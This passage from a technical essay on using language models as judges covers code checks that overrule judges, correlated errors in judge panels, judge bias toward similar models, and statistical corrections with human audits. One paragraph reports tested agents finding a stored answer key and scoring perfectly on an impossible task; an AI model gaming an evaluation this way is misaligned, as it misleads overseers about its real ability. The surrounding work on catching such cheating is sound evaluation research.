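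They compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly test whether a judge prefers the same answers as people, so they may understate the value of looking up facts. You et al. call for separate tests of how reliably these judges find evidence.

### Letting code overrule the judge

Wahi argues for a stricter system, in which a model's approval can't reverse a rejection by code. One model proposes a change to an agent's prompt. Code checks that the change is small, doesn't tell the agent to read files or run commands, and keeps the prompt in the required format. A second model then reviews the change. If it approves, the system applies the change, reruns the evaluation and undoes the change if the pass rate has dropped.

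In about 50 rounds across ten sets of tasks, Wahi counts 13 changes that these rules blocked or reversed. The reviewing model had approved six of them, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total seems too high because it includes the placeholder incident, which by Wahi's account only a human audit caught. Two other rejections occurred because the instructions allowed three new examples per change but the code allowed only one.

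Wahi also planted tasks that no honest agent could pass, after an accidental one had exposed cheating. The accidental task required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening sentence as a serious violation. Agents with access to stored files had found the answer key there and scored 47 out of 47, including on this task. Without file access, the same agent scored 68.1%. An executable check gives a copied answer full marks, so it needs this kind of protection whenever the agent being tested can use tools.

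The case for these rules has limits, most of which Wahi acknowledges. The rules catch only the problems their author anticipated, and no rule in the system could tell a serious contract fault from a trivial one. All the models came from one family, and most task sets had fewer than 20 cases. The systems are also private, so nobody else can repeat the work. On some task sets, a model judge also decides which answers pass, so the pass rates contain the judge's errors even though the rule about falling pass rates is mechanical.

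Giving code the final say also changes the balance between the two types of error. In ACD's survey, the judge passed 79% of the answers that participants failed and failed 8% of those that they passed. Suppose ACD added a code check that caught half of the bad answers and wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones, independently of the judge. The share of bad answers that pass would fall to about 40%, and the share of good answers that fail would rise to

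1 − 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.17

That trade makes more sense for reading contracts than for testing whether a model can break into software.

### What a system would lose by using only code

ACD could avoid the judge by keeping only tasks that code can score in full. In the GPT-4o run, this would remove most or all of the four clusters in which the subject never failed, such as recipes and legal drafting. These four clusters make up 13% of the task families. The restriction would also remove most of the stories and poems, and many of the abstract tasks that Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote.

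Lu and colleagues criticize earlier automated evaluations for covering only narrow areas, such as programming challenges or visual recognition, where they could miss surprising abilities. A version of ACD that used only code would have much the same weakness. Hand-written templates would narrow it further, because a template can only produce the kinds of question its author had in mind.

Chen and colleagues faced a similar limit when they had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The team scored some benchmarks with code and others with a judge, and chose problems that existing benchmarks could measure. They point out that a failure may have no benchmark because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models to measure. An automated researcher then has no score to improve, even if the failure could become dangerous in a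 stronger model.

More of these tasks can be kept if code checks part of each answer and a judge assesses the rest. Code can count the words in a story, decode a message written in an invented cipher, or test whether a sentence in an invented language uses only words from that language's dictionary. The archive should record which parts of the verdict came from code, because passing a word count is no evidence that the subject can write well.

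## Do several judges catch what one judge misses?

Code can't decide whether a story is good or a contract is well drafted, so a discovery system that keeps such tasks still needs a model's verdict on them. It could ask several models and take the majority. Suppose three judges are each right about 85% of answers, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, and the probability of this is

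0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.94

With nine such judges it rises to 0.994. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. It requires each judge to be right more often than wrong and the judges to err independently.

The first condition can fail for bad answers even if a judge is right about most answers overall. In ACD's survey, GPT-4o passed 79% of the answers that participants had marked as failing. If that is its true error rate on bad answers, a majority vote of three independent judges like it would pass even more of them, 89%. Requiring all three to approve would cut this to 49%, but the panel would then reject 22% of good answers, compared with 8% for a single judge.

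### Effective votes

The second condition fails if the judges tend to err on the same answers. The usual measure of this is the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two judges err on the same answers. If two judges each misjudge 15% of answers, the share that both misjudge is about 2% when ρ is 0 and about 9% when ρ is 0.5.

The average of *n* votes becomes less precise as ρ rises. If every pair of judges has the same ρ, the average is only as precise as that of

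*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 9/5 = 1.8 votes. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

The formula assumes that all judges have the same error rate and that all pairs have the same correlation. Real panels don't, so researchers put in the average correlation. They also need trusted labels to know which verdicts are errors. And the result describes the precision of the average vote, which isn't the same as the accuracy of the majority. Here are two invented panels on four tasks:

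| Task | Judges in panel A that err | Judges in panel B that err |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First and second |
| 2 | Second | First and third |
| 3 | Third | Second and third |
| 4 | All three | None |

In both panels, each judge errs on two of the four tasks, and each pair of judges errs together on one, as expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between judges' errors is 0, and the formula gives three effective votes for each panel. But the majority is right on three tasks in panel A and only one in panel B.

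### What real panels add

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority label from 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying the best judge requires labels.

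Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy gained 0.2 points.

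Some of these errors may arise because the models use the word "contradiction" more broadly than the annotators did. Mistaken verdicts of "contradiction" made up about half of the errors on items that all nine judges got wrong. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

Newer judges are more accurate and share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs from a standard test of judges. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, the judges were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right only 68% of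 the time.

Hossain and colleagues then built a panel of 11 judges by adding three Gemini models and five small open-weight ones. The small models' errors had almost nothing in common with those of the strong models, and the larger panel was worth 3.8 effective votes. Its majority vote was still less accurate on the standard test (91.5%) than the original three judges' majority, because the small models were wrong so often. On the safety pairs it was more accurate, at 71.3%. An auditor therefore has to test a panel's accuracy directly and can't infer it from the number of effective votes.

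The number of votes can also mislead people comparing two models. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but votes on the same pair are not independent observations. Hossain and colleagues used ten small judges and found that in up to 28% of comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately showed a significant difference between two sets of answers, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

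Voting cannot help when every model gets a question wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy, however the votes were weighted. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a shared failure rate of only about 2%, although with 17 cases the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. These models were solving problems, not judging answers, but a judge that has to work out the solution itself faces the same limit.

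Models also tend to give the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Judges and subjects that err alike

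Shared mistakes also affect how a judge scores other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity called CAPA. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so CAPA counts only the agreement beyond that:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

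Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.65. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is 0.28. Unlike a simple correlation of errors, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

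Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without a reference answer, much as ACD's judge does. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, because the more similar models were often also more accurate. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

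Shared mistakes are again a likely reason. If so, replacing GPT-4o as the judge of its own answers with another company's model would remove the family connection but leave any mistakes the two models share. Goel and colleagues found only a correlation, and note that proving the cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

They also compared 130 models with others of about the same ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The high correlation between the judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2026 fits this trend.

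Faulty answer keys could account for part of both results. If a key is wrong on 4% of questions, strong models will all be marked wrong on those questions. For models scored as right 92% of the time, this would make up half of their apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues showed that a few random label errors hardly changed the correlation among their ten small judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels made up a much smaller share of their apparent errors.

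### What a panel can cancel

A panel works best against faults that only one judge has. If one of three judges makes a mistake on an answer, the other two outvote it. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven judges compared answers about images with a reference answer. Their majority matched human verdicts on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. Because the judges had the reference, they didn't have to supply the answer themselves, so more of their mistakes were probably slips that the others didn't repeat. A majority can also overrule an unusually strict judge, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026).

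A judge's leniency towards models from its own family is also a fault of this kind. *CAREBench*, the child-safety benchmark, uses a panel of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each scores a response from 1 (safe) to 5, and the response fails if the weighted average reaches 1.7. The weights are 0.70 for Opus, 0.25 for GPT and 0.05 for Gemini. If the other two judges give a 1, a 2 from Opus is enough to fail the response, but a 5 from Gemini is not.

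The benchmark's developers chose these weights to match human labels. Agreement with the labels, measured by kappa, was 0.55 with these weights, 0.50 with equal weights and 0.46 with a majority of yes-or-no verdicts. Two parents who labelled the same responses reached 0.52. The comparison favours the chosen rule because the developers tuned it on the same calibration set they used for the comparison.

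Raw failure rates had shown no strong family pattern, but a regression on 7,489 individual verdicts found a modest one. It has the form

log-odds of failing a response = *α* + *β*·(same family) + judge's strictness + response model's tendency to fail

and *β* came out at −0.35. This multiplies the odds of failure by 0.70 when judge and response come from the same family. A response with a 30% chance of failing under an unrelated judge would have a 23% chance under a related one. With *β* in the equation, the terms for the response models compare them as if no judge were related to any of them, and their order stayed the same.

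This correction adjusts the comparison between models but doesn't correct individual verdicts. It also uses the same *β* for all three families, which could hide a large bias in one of them. It can only detect leniency that differs between judges. If all three were too lenient toward Claude's responses, that leniency would appear in the regression as a real strength of Claude's.

A panel's verdicts also depend on which models are in it. Awuni and colleagues compared panels with one balanced by model family and found that the difference in make-up changed the outcome in 18.5% of comparisons between two answers.

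Voting can't correct leniency that all the judges share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), each of the four judges passed more responses than the stricter clinician did. The majority rule added to the leniency by counting a 2–2 tie as a pass. Requiring unanimous approval seemed to match the clinicians better, but the test had only 50 responses.

A vote can't fix an ill-posed task either. ACD's task of replacing "dog" with "cat" had several defensible answers. A panel would show which reading most models choose, but ACD would still record a strength or failure that depends on the wording. A vote also can't correct a wrong answer key in the judges' criteria or supply evidence missing from the text they all read.

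### Dividing the work

Judges can also check different things instead of voting on the same question. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called IneqMath around this idea. A typical problem asks for the largest constant *C* such that *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*) for all positive *a* and *b*. One judge checks whether the final answer, here 2, matches the key. Four others each look for one flaw in the working:

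- The toy-case judge looks for a general claim that rests on a few examples, such as *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.
- The logical-gap judge looks for missing or unjustified steps.
- The approximation judge looks for rounded values, such as 1.414 for √2, where the proof needs exact ones.
- The computation judge turns the arithmetic into Python code and runs it.

A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five judges. Grok 3 mini gave the right final answer to 71.5% of the problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five.

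Sheng and colleagues compared the five judges with human labels on 80 solutions and report an overall F1 of 0.93, which is the average of the judges' separate scores. Nobody has published an F1 for their combined verdict. A single general judge, asked to check everything at once, agreed poorly with the labels. Among the five, the final-answer judge scored 1.00 but the computation judge scored only 0.80, and always giving the more common verdict would have scored 0.75. The computation judge's published precision, recall and accuracy imply that it misclassified 22 of the 32 solutions in one class.

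Requiring a solution to pass all five judges reduces false successes but increases false failures. If each judge independently rejects 2% of sound solutions, the five together reject nearly 10%. The judges also miss flaws outside their five categories, much as Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed invented promises.

Dividing the labour among judges still has an advantage over voting, because the judges don't need to make different errors. The same model can fill several roles, as long as each narrow question is easier than the general one. For a legal draft, separate judges could check whether the required clauses are present, whether the terms are consistent and whether the cited law exists. ACD would have to show its judges the subject's working before it could divide the labour.

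### When the judges disagree

Even a panel that adds little accuracy can show which verdicts need a human reviewer. The figures from two of the panels above show how much depends on the task:

| | Kohli | *Composition, Not Conversation* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 9 | 11 |
| Judges had a reference answer | No | Yes |
| Share of verdicts that were unanimous | 32% | 28% |
| Error rate when unanimous | 9.1% | 0.9% |
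| Error rate when split | 36.9% | 5.2% |

In both studies, split verdicts were wrong far more often than unanimous ones. A person who reviewed every split verdict in Kohli's study would have found 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 items. Reviewing only the closest votes would take less time but miss more errors.

When judges disagree, some researchers have another model decide. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 judge each case separately, and GPT-6 Astra decides the cases on which they differ. This costs little, but Astra comes from the same developer as GPT-6.1 Sol and may make the same mistakes. The method also can't catch errors that all three judges share, because those cases are never sent to Astra.

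Unanimous errors are the harder problem. Kohli's nine judges were wrong in 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts. The figure would have been about 0.02% for equally accurate judges whose errors were independent. On a hard task, unanimity would be weak evidence even if the judges were independent. Suppose half of the answers to a task are right, and three independent judges all pass one answer. If each judge is right 85% of the time, the answer has a 99.5% chance of being correct. If the task is so hard that each judge is right only 55% of the time, the chance is 65%. With the same 55% accuracy, the chance is 17% for a surprising success, where perhaps one answer in ten is right. Shared errors would lower all three figures.

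When the judges are unanimous, their level of agreement can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, proposes a test for these cases. A model writes search queries for evidence against the unanimous answer, the system retrieves the documents, and all the models answer again using them. An answer that the models abandon is a good candidate for human review. The test needs relevant documents, which exist for a drug or a law but not for a language that a scientist model has just invented. For such tasks, human reviewers have to sample unanimous verdicts as well as split ones, or they will miss the mistakes that all the judges share.

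## How much human checking is needed?

The amount of human checking needed depends on what the auditor wants to know. In a *spot audit*, people grade a random sample of the answers the judge has scored. By carefully grading 200 answers, they can estimate a model's overall success rate to within about six percentage points. Thousands of extra verdicts from a model judge narrow that margin less than one might expect. Confirming that a particular discovery is real requires a separate check, because the random sample probably won't include it.

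### How an accurate judge can mislead

Suppose the subject truly succeeds on a share *b* of tasks. The judge passes a share *p* of the good answers and fails a share *q* of the bad ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the bias in the judge's success rate as

bias = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*

and the agreement rate as

*r* = *bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*

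The first term of the bias is the rate of false successes and the second is the rate of false failures. They cancel if they are equal, but if all the judge's errors go in one direction, the bias is as large as the disagreement rate, 1 − *r*. A judge that agrees with humans on 90% of answers could therefore produce a measured success rate of 90% or 70% for a model whose true rate is 80%.

When an auditor compares two models, the judge may overrate one and underrate the other. If the judge agrees with humans on 90% of each model's answers, the order is guaranteed to be right only when the true gap is more than 20 points, or 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is the agreement rate. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and colleagues calculate that the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each model.

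A judge's errors distort rankings most when they depend on which model it is scoring. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge gives A 95 points, because A shares 15 of its mistakes, and gives B only 85. A model loses a point for every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

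Dorner and colleagues showed this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They created a series of fictitious models, each better than the last, by correcting some of the mistakes in Claude Sonnet's answers. When they graded these models against GPT-4's own answers, which were right 84% of the time, the order came out badly scrambled. The same happened when they used Llama3-70B, which was 79% accurate, to grade ten real models at the top of the MMLU rankings. But a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, and made its mistakes at random, kept the order almost intact.

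### Correcting a success rate

If an auditor knows *p* and *q*, simple algebra recovers the true success rate from the rate *a* that the judge reports:

*b* = (*a* + *q* − 1) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends using it for model judges and estimating *p* and *q* from an audit.

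ACD's report on GPT-4o gives an overall success rate of 87.57%. The true rate could be quite different, depending on the error rates:

| Good answers passed (*p*) | Bad answers failed (*q*) | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 89% |
| 97% | 50% | 80% |
| 92% | 21% | 66% |

The first two pairs of error rates are only illustrative. With the first pair, the judge passes 30% of the bad answers, but its reported rate is still slightly too low because good answers are so common that the 5% it rejects outnumber the bad answers it passes.

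The third pair comes from ACD's human survey and is accurate only if the participants graded correctly. The corrected rate it gives is very unstable because *p* + *q* − 1 is only 0.13, so the formula multiplies any error in the reported rate by almost eight. The reported rate for the whole archive is just 1.5 points lower than the judge's pass rate in the survey, but that difference lowers the corrected rate from 78.5% to 66%. The uncertainty in *p* and *q* adds a margin of error of at least 15 points either way. Some of ACD's scores come from code, which has its own error rates, so a proper correction would treat those tasks separately.

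A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may also be wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two small models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, and the true difference fell well outside the confidence interval. The judge was much worse at spotting Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's, and the shared correction magnified the difference. To compare GPT-4o with Llama3-8B on ACD's tasks, an auditor would therefore need to check answers from both.

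### Adding audited corrections to cheap verdicts

A second method, *prediction-powered inference*, doesn't need *p* and *q*. Angelopoulos and others introduced it in 2023. Suppose a judge has scored 5,000 answers.

1. People grade a random 200 of them.
2. On the other 4,800 answers, the judge's success rate is 88%.
3. On the 200 audited answers, people pass 160 (80%) and the judge passes 172 (86%), with 16 false successes and 4 false failures. The judge is 6 points too generous.
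4. The estimate is 88% − 6 points = 82%.

The estimate is the judge's average verdict on the unaudited answers plus the average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the audited ones. It is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many random samples, however inaccurate the judge is.

A poor judge can still make the estimate noisier than the audit alone, because the corrections vary so much from answer to answer. The usual solution is to mix the estimate with the plain audit result, here 80%, and give the estimate the weight

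*λ* = covariance of human and judge verdicts / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of judge verdicts]

where *n* is the number of audited answers and *N* the number of unaudited ones. In this example *λ* is 0.73 and the final estimate is 81.5%. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary between samples, is 0.028 for the audit alone and 0.022 for the mixture. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human ones, *λ* is zero and the auditor simply relies on the audit.

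Lee and colleagues' correction has no such safeguard and can do worse than the audit alone. By their formula, if a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers and the subject succeeds on 80% of tasks, the judge must be right about 89% of the time before its verdicts help. This holds even if the verdicts are free and unlimited. The researchers tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

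Lee and colleagues argue that their method still works when the success rate changes between the audit and the evaluation, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. This could matter in ACD, where an audit of early tasks might not represent later ones. But their method requires *p* and *q* to stay the same, and harder tasks may well change those too. Auditing a fresh random sample from the whole archive avoids both problems.

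In Fiedler's biology example, prediction-powered inference with a separate audit for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises researchers to report *p* and *q* for each model, with confidence intervals, and to make weaker claims when the judge is poor.

### Why the judge saves at most half the work

The value of the judge's verdicts depends on *ρ*, their correlation with the human verdicts. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, each human grading is worth as much as

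1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

gradings without the judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better if it draws the audited answers at random and uses only the pass-or-fail verdicts. Their main theorem then says that

if 0.5 ≤ *r* ≤ *b*, then *ρ*² ≤ 0.5

If the judge is right no more often than the model being tested succeeds, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with millions of judge verdicts.

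For 200 audited tasks and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error of the audit alone is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028

With the judge's help, the standard error can't fall below 0.020, which is what 400 audits would give without a judge. At that limit, the 95% margin of error shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.9. The limit can't be reached at this success rate, because the formulas for *r* and *ρ* give a best possible factor of 1.6 and a standard error of 0.022. That best case comes from a judge that never passes a bad answer but rejects a quarter of the good ones.

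ACD's survey meets the theorem's condition, since the judge agreed with participants on 77% of answers, less than the 79% that participants passed. The judge's verdicts were so weakly correlated with the participants' (*ρ*² = 0.03) that 200 audits combined with the judge would be about as informative as 206 audits alone. The theorem doesn't apply to Chae and colleagues' fire-safety study, where GPT-4o had the official replies, because the agreement rate was 88% and the subject succeeded on 72% of questions. With a *ρ*² of 0.57 in that study, 200 audits combined with the judge would be about as informative as 470 alone.

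A model that judges itself is likely to fall under the limit. In the extreme case, it solves each task again, gets the same answer every time and so passes everything. Its agreement rate then equals its success rate, and its verdicts save no human work. A real judge does somewhat better because its second attempt sometimes differs from the first, which is a sign that the task is hard.

The limit is looser when checking is easier than solving. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the subject, each human grading can count as up to four gradings. Dorner and colleagues found a much smaller factor in practice. On MMLU, it was often well below two, and it exceeded two only when the leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed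 below two even when the strongest model in the experiment judged the weakest.

Letting the judge express doubt helps a little. When Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability that each MMLU answer was right, instead of a yes or no, its verdicts became more useful for every model tested. But the factor stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. All these judges are old now. Newer ones would save more work when judging old models, but the theorem still applies when the model being judged is at least as good as the judge.

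### Accepting a small bias

The theorem covers only unbiased methods. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a small bias to reduce noise. Their method searches for the failure rate and judge error rates that make the observed verdicts most likely, considering only judge error rates within set bounds.

Shen and colleagues calculated these bounds from the audited answers, but an auditor who already knows roughly how often the judge errs could supply them directly. If the judge catches 28 of 40 failures in an audit, for example, the method allows a true catch rate between about 61% and 77%. The bounds keep the method from estimating an implausible rate when the audit is small.

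The mean squared error of their estimates was up to 9% lower than that of other methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. Achieving a 30% reduction by adding audits instead would take about 43% more of them. The method is useful when only a small audit is possible, but an audit is still needed.

Wrong bounds cause a bias that more data won't remove. When failures are rare, most of the risk comes from misjudging how often the judge fails good answers. If 10% of answers are bad, an error in the estimated share of good answers the judge fails causes nine times as much bias as an equal error in the estimated share of bad answers it catches.

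### Choosing which answers to audit

Auditors can also learn more from the same number of gradings by concentrating on answers that the judge is more likely to have got wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best policy is to audit each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the expected squared error is the probability that the verdict is wrong. If the judge errs on 25% of hard tasks and 1% of easy ones, people should audit hard tasks at five times the rate of easy ones.

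To keep the estimate unbiased, each correction counts in inverse proportion to the answer's chance of being selected for checking. An error counts ten times if the answer had a one-in-ten chance of selection, and twice if it had a one-in-two chance. If half the tasks are hard and half are easy, this plan reduces the noise from the corrections by almost a third compared with a uniform sample of the same size. The gain disappears if the judge is equally reliable on all tasks. It also depends on predicting where the judge will err, which is hard before any audit, though disagreement among several judges can provide a first guess.

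Sampling by topic ensures that the audit covers every kind of task. With ACD's 25 clusters, 200 audits would allow eight per cluster, which is enough to improve the overall estimate but too few to show that the judge is reliable in any one cluster. If the judge makes no errors in a cluster's eight audits, its true error rate there could still be as high as 31%.

The saving rarely exceeds a factor of two within individual topics either. Dorner and colleagues calculated it separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below two in every subject. When a stronger Claude model judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects.

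Surprising results deserve a larger share of the audit because they are more likely to be errors. ACD's final report highlights at most 150 surprising results, so people could check all of those and a random sample of the rest. In the overall estimate, each highlighted result would count once, and each result in the random sample would count for more because it also represents results that nobody checked. Weighting all the checked results equally would overstate the judge's error rate, since surprising results are overrepresented among them.

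### Showing that failures are rare

Sometimes the auditor only needs to know whether a failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn such a limit into a threshold for the judge's verdicts. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails on less than 10% of tasks, and the judge fails 70% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. A model exactly at the limit would then get a failing verdict on

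0.70 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 11.5%

of tasks. The developer needs a rate clearly below this. With 10,000 verdicts, and a 5% risk of wrongly approving a model at the limit, the threshold is 11.0% if the judge's error rates are known exactly.

But the developer has to estimate those error rates. If they come from 200 audited answers, 20 of them failures, the threshold drops to 8.5%, and a model would need a true failure rate of about 5.4% to have an even chance of passing. If the developer ignored the judge and used only the 200 human verdicts, a true rate of 6.5% would give it the same chance. In this example, the judge's 10,000 extra verdicts make the test worse. Feng and colleagues identify which judges help and which don't, and they concede that tests based on prediction-powered inference are better at recognizing safe models. Their own test has the advantage of showing the effect of the judge's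 errors.

### Confirming one alarming discovery

Nobody can tell from an accurate overall rate which verdicts are wrong. Even after an audit lowers a success rate from 88% to 82%, any particular success in the archive may still be false.

For rare capabilities, reviewing the findings takes much less work than proving that the judge is reliable. In the earlier example of a capability that 2% of tasks reveal, an expert could review all 116 reported discoveries and pick out the 18 real ones. Relying on the judge instead would require one that passes fewer than about 0.2% of bad answers. To show with 95% confidence that a judge meets this standard, people would need to grade about 1,500 bad answers and find that the judge had passed none of them.

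Reviewing the reported discoveries can't recover the ones the judge missed. In the example, the judge missed two among 884 unreported tasks, so a random sample of 200 would probably find one or none. If the capability is dangerous, it makes more sense to design new tests for it than to read old failures.

The reviewer of a single finding should repeat the task and check what exactly succeeded or failed. For example, Lu and colleagues asked Llama3-8B to explain RSA, a widely used encryption method, and to calculate the keys for the prime numbers 61 and 53 and the public exponent 17. Llama3-8B gave only the numbers, and they titled this failure "Missing RSA Explanation". But the private key it gave, 1931, is also wrong. A valid key multiplied by 17 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 60 × 52 = 3,120. This one leaves 1,627, and a correct key would be 2753. The missing explanation may be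 only a matter of format, but the wrong key is an arithmetic error that would make the encryption useless.

For a reported break-in, a security expert can do the equivalent check by running the attack on an isolated copy of the software. The expert can then change the details and see whether the model still succeeds, which helps distinguish a general ability from a lucky attempt.

### Who should do the grading

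All these methods assume that the human verdicts are correct. If the graders make mistakes too, a larger audit reduces random error but not the bias from those mistakes. Suppose a model's true success rate is 80%, and hurried graders pass half of the bad answers and reject 5% of the good ones. They will report a success rate of about 86%, however many answers they grade. The typical error is about 6 points with 2,000 of these gradings, but less than 3 points with 200 gradings by experts who make no mistakes.

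Some tasks take time to check more than expertise. One success in ACD's report on GPT-4o is a task about the creases left by folding a square sheet of paper along both diagonals and both middle lines. GPT-4o answered that the creases divide the square into eight triangles, and anyone with a sheet of paper can quickly confirm this. Another task asked for instructions for folding a paper crane. A grader has to fold the crane to find out whether the instructions work, which would be difficult in the two minutes that ACD's survey allowed. Checking a contract or a proof also requires training.

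Crowdworkers can still be useful in place of the judge. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any cheap but biased grader, so a small sample of expert grades can also correct many quick human grades. The same limit on savings applies if the crowdworkers are right less often than the subject.

Even careful graders may disagree because the criteria are vague. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) examines whether language models hold to their answers or give way when challenged. Its validation set had 152 items, chosen to cover several models and both outcomes. Two people labelled 30 of the items, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.395. The judge's agreement with them was 0.405 to 0.469. The difference means little with so few items, but human labels this inconsistent are a poor standard for correcting a judge. An audit should therefore include some answers that two people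 grade independently, and the graders should settle their disagreements before anyone calculates a correction.

Graders should also give their verdicts before they see the judge's. The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's assessment first tended to agree with it even when it was wrong. Time pressure strengthens this tendency.

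This kind of approval makes the success rate an audit reports less accurate but seemingly more precise. In the audit of 200 answers above, the judge made 16 false successes and 4 false failures. If the graders had seen its verdicts and let half of each kind of error stand, the measured agreement would have risen from 90% to 95%, and the correction would have shrunk from 6 points to 3. The standard error, before any mixing with the plain audit result, would also have fallen from 0.022 to 0.016.

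Using a second model as the reviewer doesn't avoid the problem. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested model judges on decisions about whether two database entries describe the same thing. Reversing the decision shown to the judge changed its score by more than two points in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the test. The scores did not always move towards the decision shown, so the judges weren't simply deferring to it. But a reviewer whose scores depend so heavily on the decision it is shown can't provide an independent check.

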